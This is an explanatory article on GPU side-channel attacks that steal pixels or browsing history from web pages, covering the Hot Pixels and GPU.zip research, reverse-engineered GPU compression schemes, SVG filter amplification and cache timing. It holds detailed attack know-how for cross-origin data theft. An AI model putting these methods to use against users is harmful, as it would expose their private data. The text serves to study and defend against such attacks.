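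At 8.1 seconds per pixel, stealing a line of text 100 pixels wide and 10 pixels high would take two and a quarter hours. On the M1 it would take more than six hours, plus the time needed to heat the laptop. Wang and colleagues' attack, which uses the CPU's clock speed, would take about 14 minutes at its fastest rate of 0.86 seconds per pixel.

Such comparisons need some caution. Fayolle, De Almeida Braga and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect*, reviewed 83 papers on side-channel attacks and found that 11 gave no error rate. They could assess comparisons with earlier work in 52 of the papers and judged those comparisons unfair in 35, mostly because the papers compared their results with raw numbers from different hardware or conditions. A leak rate accounts for errors, but not for differences in hardware, such as a desktop computer and a phone, or in the image being stolen,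 such as a checkerboard and a logo.

### Shorter measurements

The researchers also varied the measuring time per pixel on the RX 6600 and reported the other accuracies as differences from the accuracy at 8 seconds. The accuracies below are calculated from an assumed 94% at 8 seconds, treating those differences as percentage points.

| Seconds per pixel | Accuracy | Leak rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|
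| 17 | 96% | 0.045 |
| 8 | 94% | 0.084 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.17 |
| 1.6 | 85% | 0.24 |

Taneja and colleagues concluded that 17-second measurements were not worth the extra time and that shorter ones were notably less accurate. In the faster copies, the outlines of the logo were still partly intact, but the smooth areas were much noisier. However, the shortest measurement leaked the most information per second, almost three times as much as the baseline.

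In principle, an attacker could exploit this by taking several short readings of each pixel. Five readings of 1.6 seconds take 8 seconds. If each were 85% accurate and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The single 8-second measurement was right only about 94% of the time, which suggests that some errors last longer than one short reading, perhaps because the card's speed drifts or the threshold is slightly off. If so, repeating the measurement immediately would not remove them.

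### Evidence that clock speed is the cause

If data-dependent clock speed causes the difference in drawing time, the difference should disappear when the clock speed is fixed. Taneja and colleagues tested this by comparing black and white pixels at variable and fixed clock speeds. For these tests, they modified the browsers to provide much more precise times than a normal web page receives.

Hot Pixels tested the RX 6600 with its clock locked several steps below its top speed, to keep the card away from its power and temperature limits. The difference between black and white disappeared, which is good evidence that the attack on this card depends on changes in clock speed.

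It is weaker evidence that the 100 W power limit causes those changes. 250 frames took about 6 seconds with the clock locked and about 7.6 seconds with the default settings. If the filters were the same in both runs, the card must have run more slowly on average with the default settings. The power limit cannot easily explain this, because the researchers locked the clock at a speed the card could hold without reaching the limit. The card may have lowered its speed between frames, as graphics cards do to save energy. The paper does not discuss the difference.

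Apple provides no way to lock the M1's clock, so Hot Pixels compared two machines. On the MacBook Air, which throttles, 100 frames took between about 2.5 and 2.9 seconds, and the times for black and white differed. On the Mac mini, which stays at its top speed, 100 frames took about 2.5 seconds for either colour. The two machines contain the same chip but differ in temperature and construction, so this test is less direct than locking the clock. It still indicates that the attack would fail on a Mac mini. TechSpot described Apple's chips as apparently the most secure based on results from two MacBook Airs, the Macs whose GPUs do throttle.

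The RTX 3060 result is harder to explain because the card's clock speed stayed constant in every kernel test. The colour of a pixel should therefore not have affected the drawing time, yet the attack classified 75.4% of the pixels correctly. The researchers list the card among those they locked for the control experiment, but they published that experiment's results only for the M1 and the RX 6600.

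The card's clock speed may still have varied during the attack. The kernels ran in an endless loop, whereas a browser sends the GPU work one frame at a time, and the card may manage its speed differently in the two cases. A record of the clock speed during the attack would show whether it varied.

Memory traffic could be another cause. In *GPU.zip*, Wang and colleagues read pixels on a laptop version of the RTX 3060 with 96.9% accuracy, and they had preliminary evidence that memory traffic on Nvidia's discrete GPUs depends on a pixel's colour. But their attack turns a white pixel into noise, which compresses badly. In *Hot Pixels*, the GPU blurs a plain surface whether the pixel is black or white, and both surfaces should compress well. Compression is therefore a possible but not especially good explanation for the *Hot Pixels* result on the RTX 3060.

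### Finding visited sites in Safari

Because Safari sends no cookies to frames from other sites, Taneja and colleagues tried to recover the user's browsing history instead of private pages. Their page displays links to other sites, with visited links set to white and unvisited ones to black. Safari reports every link as unvisited to the page's script but still draws each link in the colour for its real state. The page applies the filter stack to only one pixel of each link because all of the link's pixels have the same colour.

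Safari 16.2 ran its filters on the CPU, so this attack depends on the CPU's clock speed. The researchers tested 50 popular websites, half of which they had visited beforehand. A false positive is an unvisited site that the attack reports as visited, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Device | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy | Minutes per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 13 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 3.1 |
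| iPhone 12 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 99.0% | 3.5 |
| MacBook Air (M2) | 3.3% | 5.9% | 94.8% | 3.1 |
| MacBook Air (M1) | 15.1% | 8.9% | 88.8% | 4.5 |

The attack takes three to five minutes per link, so checking all 50 takes between two and a half and almost four hours. It leaks about 0.002 to 0.005 bits per second. The researchers suspect it is slower than the GPU attack because the CPU also runs many unrelated programs, which add noise. But each bit can reveal more than in the pixel attack, because it can show that someone has visited a particular site, such as a clinic's.

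Outside the test, most people will have visited far fewer than half of the sites on an attacker's list, so false positives matter more. Suppose a user of the M1 MacBook Air has visited 5 of the 100 sites on the list. At the error rates in the table, the attack would correctly report about four of them, but it would also report eight or nine sites the user had never visited. On the iPhones, there would be one false report or none.

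To check the cause, the researchers again compared the M1 MacBook Air with a Mac mini, and the difference between black and white disappeared on the Mac mini. They don't report a similar test for the iPhones.

It is less clear which property of the data slows the CPU down. The explanation for the pixel attack starts from white's higher Hamming weight, but Hamming weight alone had no clear effect on the M1's CPU. Hamming distance seems more likely to be the cause. Calculations with black may consist largely of zeros, while calculations with white produce changing values and so flip more bits.

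### Recognising websites from sensor readings

The last attack requires a program on the victim's Mac that records the GPU's clock speed and power while a website loads in Chrome. The attack uses these readings to guess which site it was, but does not recover any pixels. The program needs no administrator rights, because macOS let any program read the GPU's clock speed and power.

This attack also works without throttling. As a page loads, it gives the GPU short bursts of work, and the clock speed jumps from zero to about 700 megahertz and back. Each site has its own pattern of bursts. Taneja and colleagues loaded 100 popular websites on an M1 Mac mini, recorded 15 seconds of readings each time and trained a small neural network to recognise the sites.

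On new recordings from the same Mac mini, the network's first guess was right 51% of the time. Eight hours later, the researchers tested it on a MacBook Air, where its first guess was right 27% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. The correct site was among its first five guesses 49% of the time. Five random guesses would include the correct site 5% of the time, although the paper uses 1% as the baseline here too. Accuracy probably fell on the second machine both because some of the websites had changed in the meantime and because the MacBook Air has different power and cooling limits. The network also had to choose among only 100 known sites, whereas a real user might visit one that is not on the list.

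## GPU.zip: how GPUs compress images without being asked

The leaks in *Hot Pixels* come from power, heat and clock speed. In *GPU.zip*, Wang and colleagues exploited GPUs' hidden image compression, which makes DRAM traffic depend on the image even when the clock speed is constant.

GPU makers had publicly mentioned this compression for years but kept the algorithms secret. Wang and colleagues measured its effects on four processors and worked out the algorithms in several Intel and AMD GPUs.

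### Compression that software can switch off

Security researchers already knew that the size of compressed data can reveal its content. In 2012 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo demonstrated CRIME, an attack on encrypted web traffic. Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. Common compression methods replace a repeated string with a short reference to the earlier copy. If an attacker can place a guess in the same message as a secret, a correct guess repeats part of the secret, so the message compresses to a shorter length. CRIME used this to recover login cookies from browsers' requests.

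CRIME relied on compression in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Few browsers used that feature, and disabling it stopped the attack. A year later, *BREACH* (Gluck, Harris and Prado, 2013) applied the same idea to websites' replies, which servers very often compress at the HTTP level.

Their main example was Outlook Web Access, Microsoft's webmail. Its pages contained a security token after the text "canary=" and repeated part of the address the browser had requested. The attacker made the victim's browser request an address containing "canary=" and a guess at the token's first character. A correct guess made the encrypted reply slightly shorter, so the attacker knew to move on to the second. An attacker who could observe the victim's traffic recovered the whole token about 95% of the time, often in under 30 seconds.

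Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre (2015), in *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)*, knew of no way to stop BREACH within TLS itself. Websites kept HTTP compression because, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of books on web security, disabling it would have slowed them down and raised their costs too much. But a website can disable compression for sensitive pages or keep secrets apart from user input. In *Debreach*, Paulsen, Sung and colleagues (2019) automated a more selective version of this defence with a tool that traces sensitive data through a web application and stops the compressor from compressing it. A 2025 internet standard from the IETF lets browsers use a new form of web compression only for content that the requesting page may read.

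These defences all need software that can identify when compression happens and prevent it, but an application does not always have that information. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks on Memory Compression* (2021) describes an attack on ZRAM, a Linux feature that compresses data in memory without the application's involvement. By timing decompression, the attack picked out a six-byte secret from 100 candidates in 2.25 minutes on average. Still, ZRAM is software, so whoever runs the computer can turn it off.

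Compression in hardware is harder to avoid. *Safecracker* (2020) warned that if processors compressed the data in their caches, as had been proposed, merely storing a secret would reveal something about it. Wang and colleagues describe their work as the first security study of such hidden compression in hardware already on the market.

### Saving bandwidth instead of space

A GPU can often calculate faster than memory can supply it with data. In *Getting the Most Out of Delta Color Compression*, Brennan, who designs GPU hardware at AMD, gives the example of a blue sky in a game. The sky's pixels are nearly identical, but without compression the GPU has to move every one of them in full. AMD's compression stores one value in each block of pixels at full precision and the rest as small differences.

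Games have long used another kind of image compression, which the program has to request. The BC7 format, for instance, compresses each 4-by-4 block of pixels to 16 bytes, a quarter of its normal size. The GPU can easily find any block because the compressed blocks are all the same size, but the format has to discard some detail. Applying it to every surface would visibly damage some pictures, especially after a long chain of effects.

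The GPU needs a lossless method to compress every surface safely, but no lossless method can shrink every image. A 128-byte block has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible contents, while 64 bytes can represent only 2⁵¹², so almost none of the possible blocks can be compressed to half their size. Compression still works because real images contain many of the rare blocks that do shrink. The amount of traffic therefore depends on the image's content, which causes the leak.

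The GPU must also be able to reach any pixel directly, so it cannot pack the compressed blocks one after another as a zip file does. Instead, it reserves enough space for each block at its uncompressed size and leaves part of that space unused when the block shrinks. The image takes up slightly more memory than it would uncompressed, because the GPU also stores metadata recording which blocks it has compressed. Compression still reduces memory traffic, because the GPU doesn't read or write the unused space.

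### Tiles, cache lines and metadata

Processors move data to and from memory in fixed units called cache lines, which hold 64 bytes on these chips. Each pixel takes four bytes, one each for red, green, blue and alpha (opacity), so a cache line holds 16 pixels. Compression reduces traffic only when it saves a whole cache line.

Which pixels share a line depends on how the GPU arranges the image. The simplest arrangement stores one row after another, but then a pixel and the one above it can be far apart in memory. In an image 3,000 pixels wide, they are 12,000 bytes apart. As Mesa's *Tiling* explains, this suits graphics badly, because most operations use pixels that are close together in both directions. (Mesa is an open-source library that includes many of the graphics drivers for Linux.)

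GPUs therefore use tiling, which keeps small rectangles of pixels together. On the Intel GPUs that Wang and colleagues examined, each cache line holds a 4-by-4 square of pixels, and 64 lines form a 32-by-32 tile. On the AMD GPU, each line holds 2 by 8 pixels, and the GPU compresses four lines together as an 8-by-8 block.

Intel's compression works on pairs of cache lines. According to Mesa's *Auxiliary surface compression*, older chips store two bits of metadata for each pair. A value of 00 means the pair contains uncompressed pixels, and 01 means it contains compressed pixels, typically in only one of the two lines. A value of 11 means the GPU ignores both lines and fills the area with a single colour stored elsewhere. At two bits per 128 bytes, the metadata adds about 0.2% to the size of the image. Newer chips use four bits.

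Applications take no part in this compression. The graphics-programming site asawicki.info advises developers to let the GPU choose its own internal layout in nearly all cases, and Brennan describes AMD's compression as needing no special setup. The graphics driver reserves space for the metadata and can order the GPU to decompress a surface, for example when a part of the chip that needs the surface cannot read compressed data. The driver knows which surfaces the GPU may compress, but it contains no code for compressing them. "Software-transparent" therefore means hidden from applications such as browsers.

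### Four patterns on four processors

To detect the compression from outside, Wang and colleagues drew four patterns, each 3,000 by 3,000 pixels. One was all black, and one had random colours. The third, called GRADIENT, repeated a scale of greys from left to right, with every row the same. The fourth, SKEW, used a similar scale but shifted each row relative to the one above.

For each frame, the GPU wrote the pattern to memory and read it back 20 times. Without compression or caching, this would move about 1,373 MB. The researchers ran each pattern for 400 seconds and measured the traffic with counters in the processor. They used constant-time code, and monitored the GPU's clock speed to make sure throttling did not cause the differences. Each cell below gives the DRAM traffic per frame in megabytes, then the drawing time in milliseconds.

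| Processor | Black | GRADIENT | SKEW | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-8700 | 524.5 / 70.5 | 563.1 / 70.7 | 1,050.6 / 78.2 | 1,063.0 / 78.1 |
| Intel i5-1135G7 | 451.0 / 27.6 | 452.8 / 27.6 | 453.7 / 27.5 | 893.0 / 29.4 |
| Intel i7-12700K | 491.0 / 46.3 | 493.7 / 46.6 | 490.7 / 46.6 | 787.3 / 47.4 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 4800U | 9.1 / 27.9 | 314.0 / 30.3 | 526.4 / 32.0 | 1,214.2 / 37.4 |

Every processor moved much more data for the random pattern than for the black one, although the program and the number of pixels were the same. The i7-8700 moved twice as much and the Ryzen 133 times as much.

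The SKEW results show that the processors use different algorithms. The pattern caused as much traffic as random colours on the i7-8700, but as little as black on the two newer Intel chips. On the Ryzen, all four patterns caused different amounts of traffic.

The differences in time are much smaller. Random colours took 11% longer than black on the i7-8700 and 34% longer on the Ryzen. On the i7-12700K they took only about 2% longer. That gap was 1.1 ms, and each measurement varied by roughly half a millisecond.

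### Tracing the compression to the GPU

These measurements did not show whether the GPU, the driver or the operating system compressed the images, so Wang and colleagues traced an image from the program through Mesa and the Linux kernel to the GPU.

On the Intel computers, Mesa set up two areas of memory for the image. The first contained the ordinary pixels, row by row, and the second was tiled and full of zeros, with space for metadata. Mesa then sent the GPU a command to copy the image from the first area to the second. When the GPU had finished, the second area held compressed data and filled-in metadata. No program on the CPU had touched that area in the meantime, so the GPU itself must have compressed the image.

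The AMD computer handled images similarly, except that the CPU normally cannot access the finished image. The researchers wrote an addition to the Linux kernel that removed this restriction so they could read the compressed data.

Once the GPU.zip researchers could read the compressed data, they worked out the algorithm by repeatedly giving the GPU chosen pixels and examining the bytes it produced until they understood the format. They then wrote their own decompression programs for the Intel formats and checked that they worked correctly. Their published GPU.zip code includes the documented algorithms.

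### How an 8th-generation Intel GPU compresses 32 pixels

The scheme in the i7-8700, which Intel also used in its 9th- and 10th-generation processors, works on a window 8 pixels wide and 4 high. These 32 pixels fill two 64-byte cache lines, and the GPU tries to compress them into one.

1. For each of the four channels (red, green, blue and alpha), the GPU finds the smallest value in the window.
2. It subtracts this minimum from every pixel's value in that channel. The remainder is called the residual.
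3. It works out how many bits the largest residual in each channel needs. If all the values in a channel are equal, the channel needs no bits.
4. It adds up the bits for the four channels. If the total is 14 or less, the GPU compresses the window. Otherwise it stores all 128 bytes unchanged.

The limit of 14 bits per pixel follows from the size of a cache line, which is 512 bits. The compressed data starts with a 48-bit header that has 12 bits for each of the four channels: one marks whether the channel is constant, eight store the minimum and three store the length of the residuals. That leaves 464 bits for 32 pixels, or 14 whole bits per pixel.

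The number of bits for a channel that is not constant is

bits = ⌈log₂(maximum − minimum + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. (The formula in the paper lacks the "+ 1". Without it, a channel whose residuals run from 0 to 8 would get three bits, which can only count to 7.)

In the first window of GRADIENT, the greys run from 0 at the left edge to 7 at the right. Red, green and blue each have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 7, so each needs three bits. Alpha is constant and needs none. The total of nine bits is well within the limit, so the window fits into one line.

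Wang and colleagues printed the bytes that the GPU stored for this window, which begin with 08 00 00 00 20 09 in hexadecimal. Under the rules above, these six bytes mark alpha as constant, set the minimum for every channel to 0 and specify three-bit residuals for red, green and blue.

With random colours, each channel of a window almost always contains both very low and very high values. The residuals then need eight bits in each of the three colour channels, or 24 bits per pixel, so the GPU stores the window uncompressed.

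SKEW fails to compress because its rows do not line up, even though its greys change as smoothly along each row as those in GRADIENT. In the window shown in the paper, the first row starts at 0 and the second at 141, so each colour channel needs eight bits, as with noise. A few windows in GRADIENT also contain a jump, where the scale returns from its lightest grey to black. This may be why GRADIENT caused slightly more traffic than black on the i7-8700.

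### The 11th-generation Intel and AMD schemes

The older scheme stores the same residual three times for every grey pixel, once each for red, green and blue. Intel's 11th-generation GPUs, such as the one in the i5-1135G7, can avoid this by converting the colours first. They keep the blue value and replace red and green with differences:

Co = red − blue

Cg = green − ⌊(blue + red) / 2⌋

The half-brackets mean rounding down. For a grey pixel, both differences are zero, so only the blue value needs bits. A window of SKEW then takes eight bits per pixel instead of 24 and fits within the limit, which explains why the i5-1135G7 compressed it.

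The newer scheme can also save bits when all four pixels in a 2-by-2 square are identical. If four of the eight squares in a window are uniform, the GPU stores 20 residuals instead of 32, and each can have 22 bits. Other settings compress only half of the window or compress all of it into 32 bytes. Wang and colleagues did not know what the 32-byte setting is for, since the hardware uses 64-byte lines. In their measurements, black caused no less traffic than SKEW, although black pixels would easily fit into 32 bytes.

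AMD's scheme in the Ryzen 7 4800U compresses each of the four cache lines in a block separately, then packs as many as possible into one line. A 256-byte block can shrink to 192, 128 or 64 bytes. The GPU stores each value as a difference from a neighbouring pixel instead of from a common minimum, and converts colours so that grey pixels need only one channel.

The researchers found that all four parts of a block in GRADIENT fitted into a single line. In some blocks of SKEW, only three parts did and the fourth stayed uncompressed, so those blocks took two lines. This agrees with the table, where GRADIENT caused about a quarter as much traffic as random colours and SKEW a little under half.

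The AMD GPU treats black as a special case. One metadata value marks a whole block as black, so the GPU does not need to move any of the block's pixels. The metadata for the test image is about 140 kilobytes. Moving it 40 times, for 20 writes and 20 reads, would transfer a little over 5 MB, which is not far from the 9.1 MB the researchers measured.

### When less traffic means less time

A web page cannot read the traffic counters, but it can measure time. Suppose that a job needs C seconds of calculation and has to move D bytes, and that memory can supply B bytes per second. If the GPU calculates and moves data at the same time, the job takes about

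max(C, D / B)

seconds. Compression reduces D, which saves time only if the GPU is waiting for memory, so that D / B is larger than C.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on the i7-8700 by testing reading and writing separately. In the reading test, the GPU only copied a finished image and did almost no calculation. Once the test was large enough to saturate the memory system, incompressible patterns took almost twice as long as compressible ones. The GPU moved data at nearly the same rate in both cases, but it had to move twice as much for the incompressible patterns.

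In the writing test, the GPU calculated the pattern for each pixel. It again moved twice as much data for the patterns that did not compress, but all the patterns took the same time because calculation was the bottleneck. The main test combined reading and writing, which probably explains why twice the traffic slowed it by only 11%.

The researchers then repeated the writing test while CPU programs copied large amounts of data, which reduced the memory bandwidth available to the integrated GPU. With enough of these programs running, patterns that did not compress took longer to write than those that did, and the gap grew with each program added. The same image can therefore leak through drawing time on a busy computer but not on an idle one.

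### The shared cache

Compression also leaks through the last-level cache, which the i7-8700's CPU and GPU share. An image stays compressed when it enters this cache, so a plain image takes up less space there than a noisy one.

A program on the CPU can measure how much space the image takes up. It first fills the 12 MB cache with its own data. After the GPU has drawn the image, the program times how long it takes to read its data again. Reading took 6 ms when all the data was still in the cache and 14 ms when the GPU had displaced all of it.

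Wang and colleagues measured the reading time for images of different sizes, 2,000 times for each combination of size and pattern. The time stopped rising once the image reached 12 MB, the size of the cache, for patterns that did not compress, and 24 MB for patterns that did. This twofold difference confirms the compression ratio of two without relying on the traffic counters.

The cache method works even when memory has bandwidth to spare, but it requires a cache that both processors use. The researchers used both cache timing and drawing time to steal pixels in Chrome.

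### Which GPUs compress images this way

The evidence is much stronger for Intel and AMD than for other companies:

| Company | Evidence of lossless compression | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Traffic on three integrated GPUs and compressed data read from memory | Known for the 8th to 11th generations |
| AMD | Traffic on one integrated GPU and compressed data read from memory | Known for that GPU |
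| Arm | Company documents and preliminary traffic measurements | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Company documents and preliminary traffic measurements on discrete GPUs | Unknown |
| Apple | Company documents and a successful pixel attack | Unknown |
| Qualcomm | Company documents and unspecified preliminary results | Unknown |

The i7-12700K belongs to Intel's 12th generation. Its traffic followed the same pattern as the 11th-generation chip's, but Wang and colleagues did not work out its algorithm.

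The GPU.zip website says the researchers had at least preliminary evidence for every GPU they tested, including Apple's and Qualcomm's. The paper mentions preliminary traffic measurements only for Arm and Nvidia, and gives no figures for them.

There is some indirect evidence of compression in Apple's GPUs. The pixel attack worked on an M1 Mac mini, and Taneja and colleagues had found that its GPU stays at top speed under load. Throttling is therefore an unlikely explanation, and compression is a plausible one. Ludicon's *Metal Lossy Compression Format* decodes one of Apple's image formats, but that format discards detail, so it cannot be the lossless one.

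## GPU.zip: reading pixels in Chrome through compression

Compression reveals how regular an image is, but an attack that steals pixels needs the colour of a single pixel. To steal pixels in Chrome, Wang and colleagues therefore had to make one unknown pixel determine whether millions of others would compress. They did this by multiplying the pixel by noise, as Stone had done ten years earlier.

### From one pixel to an image that does or does not compress

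The page isolates a pixel of the framed site, turns it black or white and enlarges it to a square of 2,000 by 2,000. A filter called feTurbulence generates a square of noise of the same size. Another filter, feBlend, then multiplies the two squares, and each further layer multiplies the result with the noise again:

layer 1 = noise × pixel

layer 2 = noise × layer 1

layer 3 = noise × layer 2

If the pixel is black, every layer is solid black and compresses well. If it is white, the first layer is a copy of the noise and the later layers stay noisy, so they don't compress.

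The noise can remain incompressible even though repeated multiplication darkens it (colour values count as fractions between 0 and 1). The i7-8700's GPU compresses a window of 32 pixels only if the differences within it fit into 14 bits per pixel. If red, green and blue each vary by 16 or more (out of 255) within the window, the differences need at least 15 bits per pixel, and one bright pixel among dark ones is enough to cause this.

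The layers amplify the signal. One layer of noise is 16 MB, so a chain of 20 layers writes roughly 320 MB per frame for a white pixel and about half that for a black one. Each frame also begins with a large transfer of other data, which matters less as the number of layers grows. In tests with up to about 30 layers on the i7-8700, a white pixel caused twice as much DRAM traffic as a black one, for both reads and writes.

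For these tests, the researchers used a version of Chrome that gave them access to the processor's precise clock. They also attached a debugger to Chrome's graphics process and extracted the images, which confirmed that the black layers were compressed and the noisy ones were not. They ran the attacks in the official release of Chrome with ordinary JavaScript timers.

### Measuring the drawing time

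The simplest way to detect the extra traffic is to time the frames. White pixels took longer to draw than black ones on the i7-8700, although the filters did not use all of the available memory bandwidth. The formula in the previous section, max(C, D / B), would give the same time for both colors in that case, because it holds only if the GPU can calculate and move data at the same time without either delaying the other. In a chain of filters, each layer needs the result of the one before, so the GPU probably sometimes waits for memory even when calculation takes most of the time.

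The choice of filter matters for the same reason. In the earlier attack based on the CPU's clock speed, the same model of processor took about 61.2 ms whether it drew a nearly black square or a noisy one. That attack used Gaussian blurs, whose many calculations per pixel probably hid any difference in memory traffic. The feBlend filter does very little calculation per pixel.

### Measuring the cache

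The page can also use the cache test from the previous section. It fills the last-level cache with its own array, waits for the GPU to draw the filtered square, and then times how long the array takes to read. Reading takes longer if the pixel is white. The page reads the array in a fixed but scattered order so that the processor can't predict the pattern and load the data in advance.

The difference is largest when the uncompressed image is the same size as the cache. On the i7-8700, which has a 12 MB cache, that is a square of about 1,770 by 1,770 pixels. The page also needs enough layers to keep the GPU drawing for more than 16.7 ms. Otherwise the GPU would be idle until the next frame, and other programs could disturb the cache. In Chrome, the reading times fell between about 15 and 19 ms, and the times for black and white formed two distinct groups.

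### Results on nine machines

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on a black-and-white checkerboard of 48 by 48 pixels. After the usual calibration on known pixels, the page ran the filters on each unknown pixel for a fixed time. It then discarded the highest and lowest 5% of the readings and compared the average of the rest with its thresholds.

For each machine, the researchers adjusted the size of the square, the number of layers and the measurement time. The table gives pixels per second, then accuracy. The leak rates are calculated with the formula used throughout.

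| Processor or graphics card | Drawing time | Leak rate (bits per second) | Cache | Leak rate (bits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i7-8700 | 2.0 / 99.6% | 1.92 | 2.0 / 98.3% | 1.75 |
| Intel i7-12700K | 0.5 / 93.8% | 0.33 | 2.7 / 96.2% | 2.07 |
| Intel i7-10610U | 1.0 / 98.3% | 0.88 | 0.5 / 94.3% | 0.34 |
| Intel i7-10510U | 1.2 / 95.6% | 0.89 | 1.4 / 96.9% | 1.12 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 4800U | 6.2 / 93.4% | 4.02 | 2.1 / 97.5% | 1.75 |
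| Nvidia RTX 2080 Super | 0.5 / 99.6% | 0.48 | – | – |
| Nvidia RTX 3060 Laptop | 0.5 / 96.9% | 0.40 | – | – |
| Apple M1 (Mac mini) | 0.2 / 96.8% | 0.16 | – | – |
| Google Pixel 6 | 0.2 / 68.6% | 0.02 | – | – |

On the Ryzen, an accuracy of 93.4% leaves 0.35 bits of uncertainty per pixel, so each pixel yields 0.65 bits. At 6.2 pixels per second, the attack leaks about 4 bits per second. On the i7-8700, each pixel yields 0.96 bits, but the attack reads only two pixels per second and so leaks about 1.9 bits per second. The Ryzen therefore leaks information about twice as fast, despite far more errors.

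The researchers attribute the attack's speed on the Ryzen to that chip's GPU compression, the most aggressive they tested. Black pixels cause almost no memory traffic on its GPU, so the difference in traffic between black and noise is much greater than on the Intel chips.

On the i7-12700K, the cache method leaked six times as much as measuring the drawing time. The processor's memory controller is powerful enough that the extra traffic hardly delays the GPU, which fits the difference of only 2% between black and random patterns in the earlier traffic tests. The noisy image still takes up more of the cache, regardless of memory speed.

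The attack also worked on two discrete Nvidia cards, which surprised the researchers because they had studied compression mainly in integrated GPUs. The GPU.zip website mentions only one discrete card. The attack was much weaker on the Pixel 6 phone, where 68.6% accuracy at five seconds per pixel yields about one bit of information every 50 seconds. SecurityWeek's *New GPU Side-Channel Attack Allows Malicious Websites to Steal Data* lists Qualcomm among six companies with vulnerable GPUs, but none of the nine machines in the browser test had a Qualcomm chip.

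Three of the processors were also used in the earlier test of the attack on the CPU's clock speed. With compression, the best leak rate rose from 1.10 to 1.92 bits per second on the i7-8700, from 0.57 to 1.12 on the i7-10510U and from 0.30 to 4.02 on the Ryzen. The comparison is unusually fair because both tests used the same checkerboard and version of Ubuntu, though the versions of Chrome differed. The compression attack was still much slower than the floating-point attacks on CPU filters.

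### A cache attack on Apple's chips

Wang and colleagues gave no cache results for the M1. Its CPU and GPU share a cache, but the CPU's data enters that cache only after leaving the CPU's own smaller caches. A web page that only reads a large array therefore mostly fills the CPU's own caches and gives an attacker little information about the GPU.

*EXAM* describes a way around this, based on a study of how the shared cache stores data. In Chrome, the attack took two seconds per pixel and was 92% accurate on an M1 and 94% accurate on an M3 Pro. On the M1, it was 2.5 times as fast as GPU.zip but made more errors, so it leaked about 0.3 bits per second, a little less than twice GPU.zip's rate. It also worked in Safari, at ten seconds per pixel and 84% to 85% accuracy. Video players and video calls used so much memory that they made the measurements useless.

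*EXAM* also tested whether a program on the Mac could learn anything about the screen without using filters. A white screen caused more memory use than a black one, and precise timing let the program measure 28 horizontal bands separately. When a single digit filled the screen, the program recognised it 91% of the time. This took about five minutes, and even a mouse movement during that time could spoil the reading. The method worked only when large blocks of solid colour covered most of the screen. It is uncertain why white and black differ. Both are equally regular, so compression should shrink both, unless Apple's GPUs treat zeros as a special case.

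### Stealing a username from Wikipedia

Wang and colleagues also tried to identify a visitor, since a checkerboard is an artificial target. Their page embedded Wikipedia in a frame and copied the top corner, where the site displays a logged-in user's name, pixel by pixel. Several browser windows were open during the attack, one of them playing a YouTube video.

The attack took 30 minutes on the Ryzen and read 97.0% of the pixels correctly. On the i7-8700, it took 215 minutes and read 98.3% correctly. These accuracies can't be compared directly with those for the checkerboard, because most of the area around a name is plain background. The recovered pictures are better evidence, since they show the outline of the name "Yingchenw".

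The i7-8700 was much slower here than in the checkerboard test, where it read 2.0 pixels per second. If the Ryzen read at most 6.2 pixels per second, it read no more than about 11,000 pixels in half an hour. If the i7-8700 copied the same area, it averaged less than 0.9 pixels per second. The researchers may have had to measure each pixel for longer because of the video.

Wang and colleagues describe the attack as unoptimised, and Stone's method for reading text could make it much faster. With 64 possible characters, six ideally chosen pixels are enough to identify each character, so a nine-letter name needs 54 pixels. Reading each pixel five times would take about 44 seconds at the Ryzen's checkerboard speed. This estimate assumes that the attacker knows the font and position of the text and that errors are independent. Nobody has demonstrated this on Wikipedia, but the attack could clearly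 take less than half an hour.

### Why fixing the clock speed does not stop the attack

Wang and colleagues call their side channel "purely digital", in contrast to the "analog effects" behind the two attacks that use clock speed. Those effects depend on power and heat, so they vary with a machine's cooling and power supply.

Compression does not depend on temperature or clock speed. Fixing the i7-8700's clock speed would remove the signal that frequency-based attacks measure, but its GPU would still move twice as much data for a white pixel as for a black one.

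The 96.8% accuracy on the M1 Mac mini supports this, because Taneja and colleagues had found no throttling on that model. On machines that do throttle, both effects may contribute, since processing noise also takes more power than black.

A fixed clock speed could still weaken the method that times drawing. If the GPU ran slowly enough, calculation would take so long that memory traffic no longer delayed it, and the drawing times would be nearly the same. But the noise would still take up more of the cache, so defences against throttling can't be relied on to stop GPU.zip.

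"Digital" also describes only the cause of the leak. The page still has to measure time, and other programs can disturb that measurement.

### Which browsers and websites are exposed

The attack on a user's private data works only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The browser sends the user's cookies to a framed page from another site.
2. The browser lets the enclosing page apply SVG filters to the frame.
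3. The browser draws the result with the GPU.
4. The target site allows other sites to frame it.

Without the filters, the page cannot turn a pixel into noise, and if the CPU does the drawing, the GPU has no filter layers to compress.

Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that Chrome met the first three conditions but Firefox and Safari did not meet all of them. Microsoft's Edge also met all three, according to The Hacker News (2023). *EXAM* later showed that pixels could be read in Safari, but that result does not concern the cookies.

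The first condition also depends partly on the website. Google announced on the Chromium Blog (2019) that Chrome would require developers to specify which cookies can work across sites. If a site does not mark its login cookie for cross-site use, a frame showing that site on another site displays the logged-out page, even in Chrome. Wikipedia evidently allowed both framing and the necessary cookies when the researchers tested it.

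It is unclear how many other sites show a username and allow framing. The security company Kaspersky calls Wikipedia a rare case, while *EXAM* states that many popular sites do both and names LinkedIn as well as Wikipedia. Neither source gives a count.

### How practical the attack is

Kaspersky praises the research but considers the attack "completely impractical" in its current form. Victims would have to leave the malicious page open for between half an hour and several hours while it put a heavy load on their computer, and most sites with confidential content cannot be framed anyway. (Kaspersky also attributes the leak to the time that compression takes, whereas the researchers' measurements point to the amount of data moved.)

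Wang and colleagues tell users that they probably need not worry "under most circumstances", because most sensitive sites block other sites from framing them. This is a stronger reason than the attack's slowness, which they do not cite. A site that blocks framing is safe from this attack however fast it becomes, while the time needed depends on the hardware, the target and the attacker's skill.

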